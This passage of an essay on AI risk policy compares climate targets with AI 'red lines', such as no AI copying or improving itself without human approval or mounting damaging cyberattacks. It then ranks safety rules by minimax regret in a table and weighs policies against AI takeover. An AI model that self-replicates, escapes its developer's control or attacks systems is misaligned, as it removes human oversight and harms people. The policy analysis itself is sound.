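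Governments can also agree on a target, and economists can then look for the cheapest way to meet it without using a damage function. Britain has valued carbon this way since 2009, based on the cost of meeting its emissions targets. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. That target reflects a political judgment, and it is stricter than the 2.6 °C of warming in 2100 that is optimal in Barrage and Nordhaus's model.

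Governments still face uncertainty when they turn the target into limits on emissions. If climate sensitivity is 2.5 °C, carbon dioxide can reach about 487 parts per million before long-run warming from that gas alone exceeds 2 °C. If it is 4 °C, the limit is about 396 parts per million, which the world has already passed. A government therefore has to decide how confident it wants to be of meeting the target, and for that it still needs a probability, though one about physics rather than economic damage.

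The closest equivalents for AI are "red lines", abilities or actions that no safeguard would make acceptable. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed five, which Schuett and colleagues list. One is that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another is that no AI should be able, on its own, to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Thermometers can show when the world passes 2 °C, but people could disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed an ability to do "serious" harm.

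A government that can't choose between models can look for a rule that does reasonably well in all of them. One way is to calculate each rule's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best rule in the same scenario, and choose the rule whose largest regret is smallest. Gan's simulations of a one-year AI delay allow this calculation for the rules the AI Futures Project proposed. The table gives each rule's regret in percentage points of catastrophe risk, depending on how productive safety research turns out to be.

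| Rule | As productive as assumed | Half as productive | Productivity triples as models improve | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pause, with safety research | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Older models for AI research | 52 | 41 | 46 | 52 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 49 | 56 | 0 | 56 |

Minimum shares of computing power perform much better, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each scenario is. But the result depends on which scenarios are in the table. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares leave a risk of 80 percent and an early pause leaves about 70 percent. Adding that case raises the largest regret for minimum shares to at least 10 points, which erases their advantage over the pause.

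Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The two conditions can lead to different choices. Better protection against hackers meets the first condition because it is useful even if AI doesn't threaten humanity, but it might do little against a system that its own developer can't control. A long pause might prevent a takeover if the risk is high, but it would needlessly delay new medicines if the risk is negligible.
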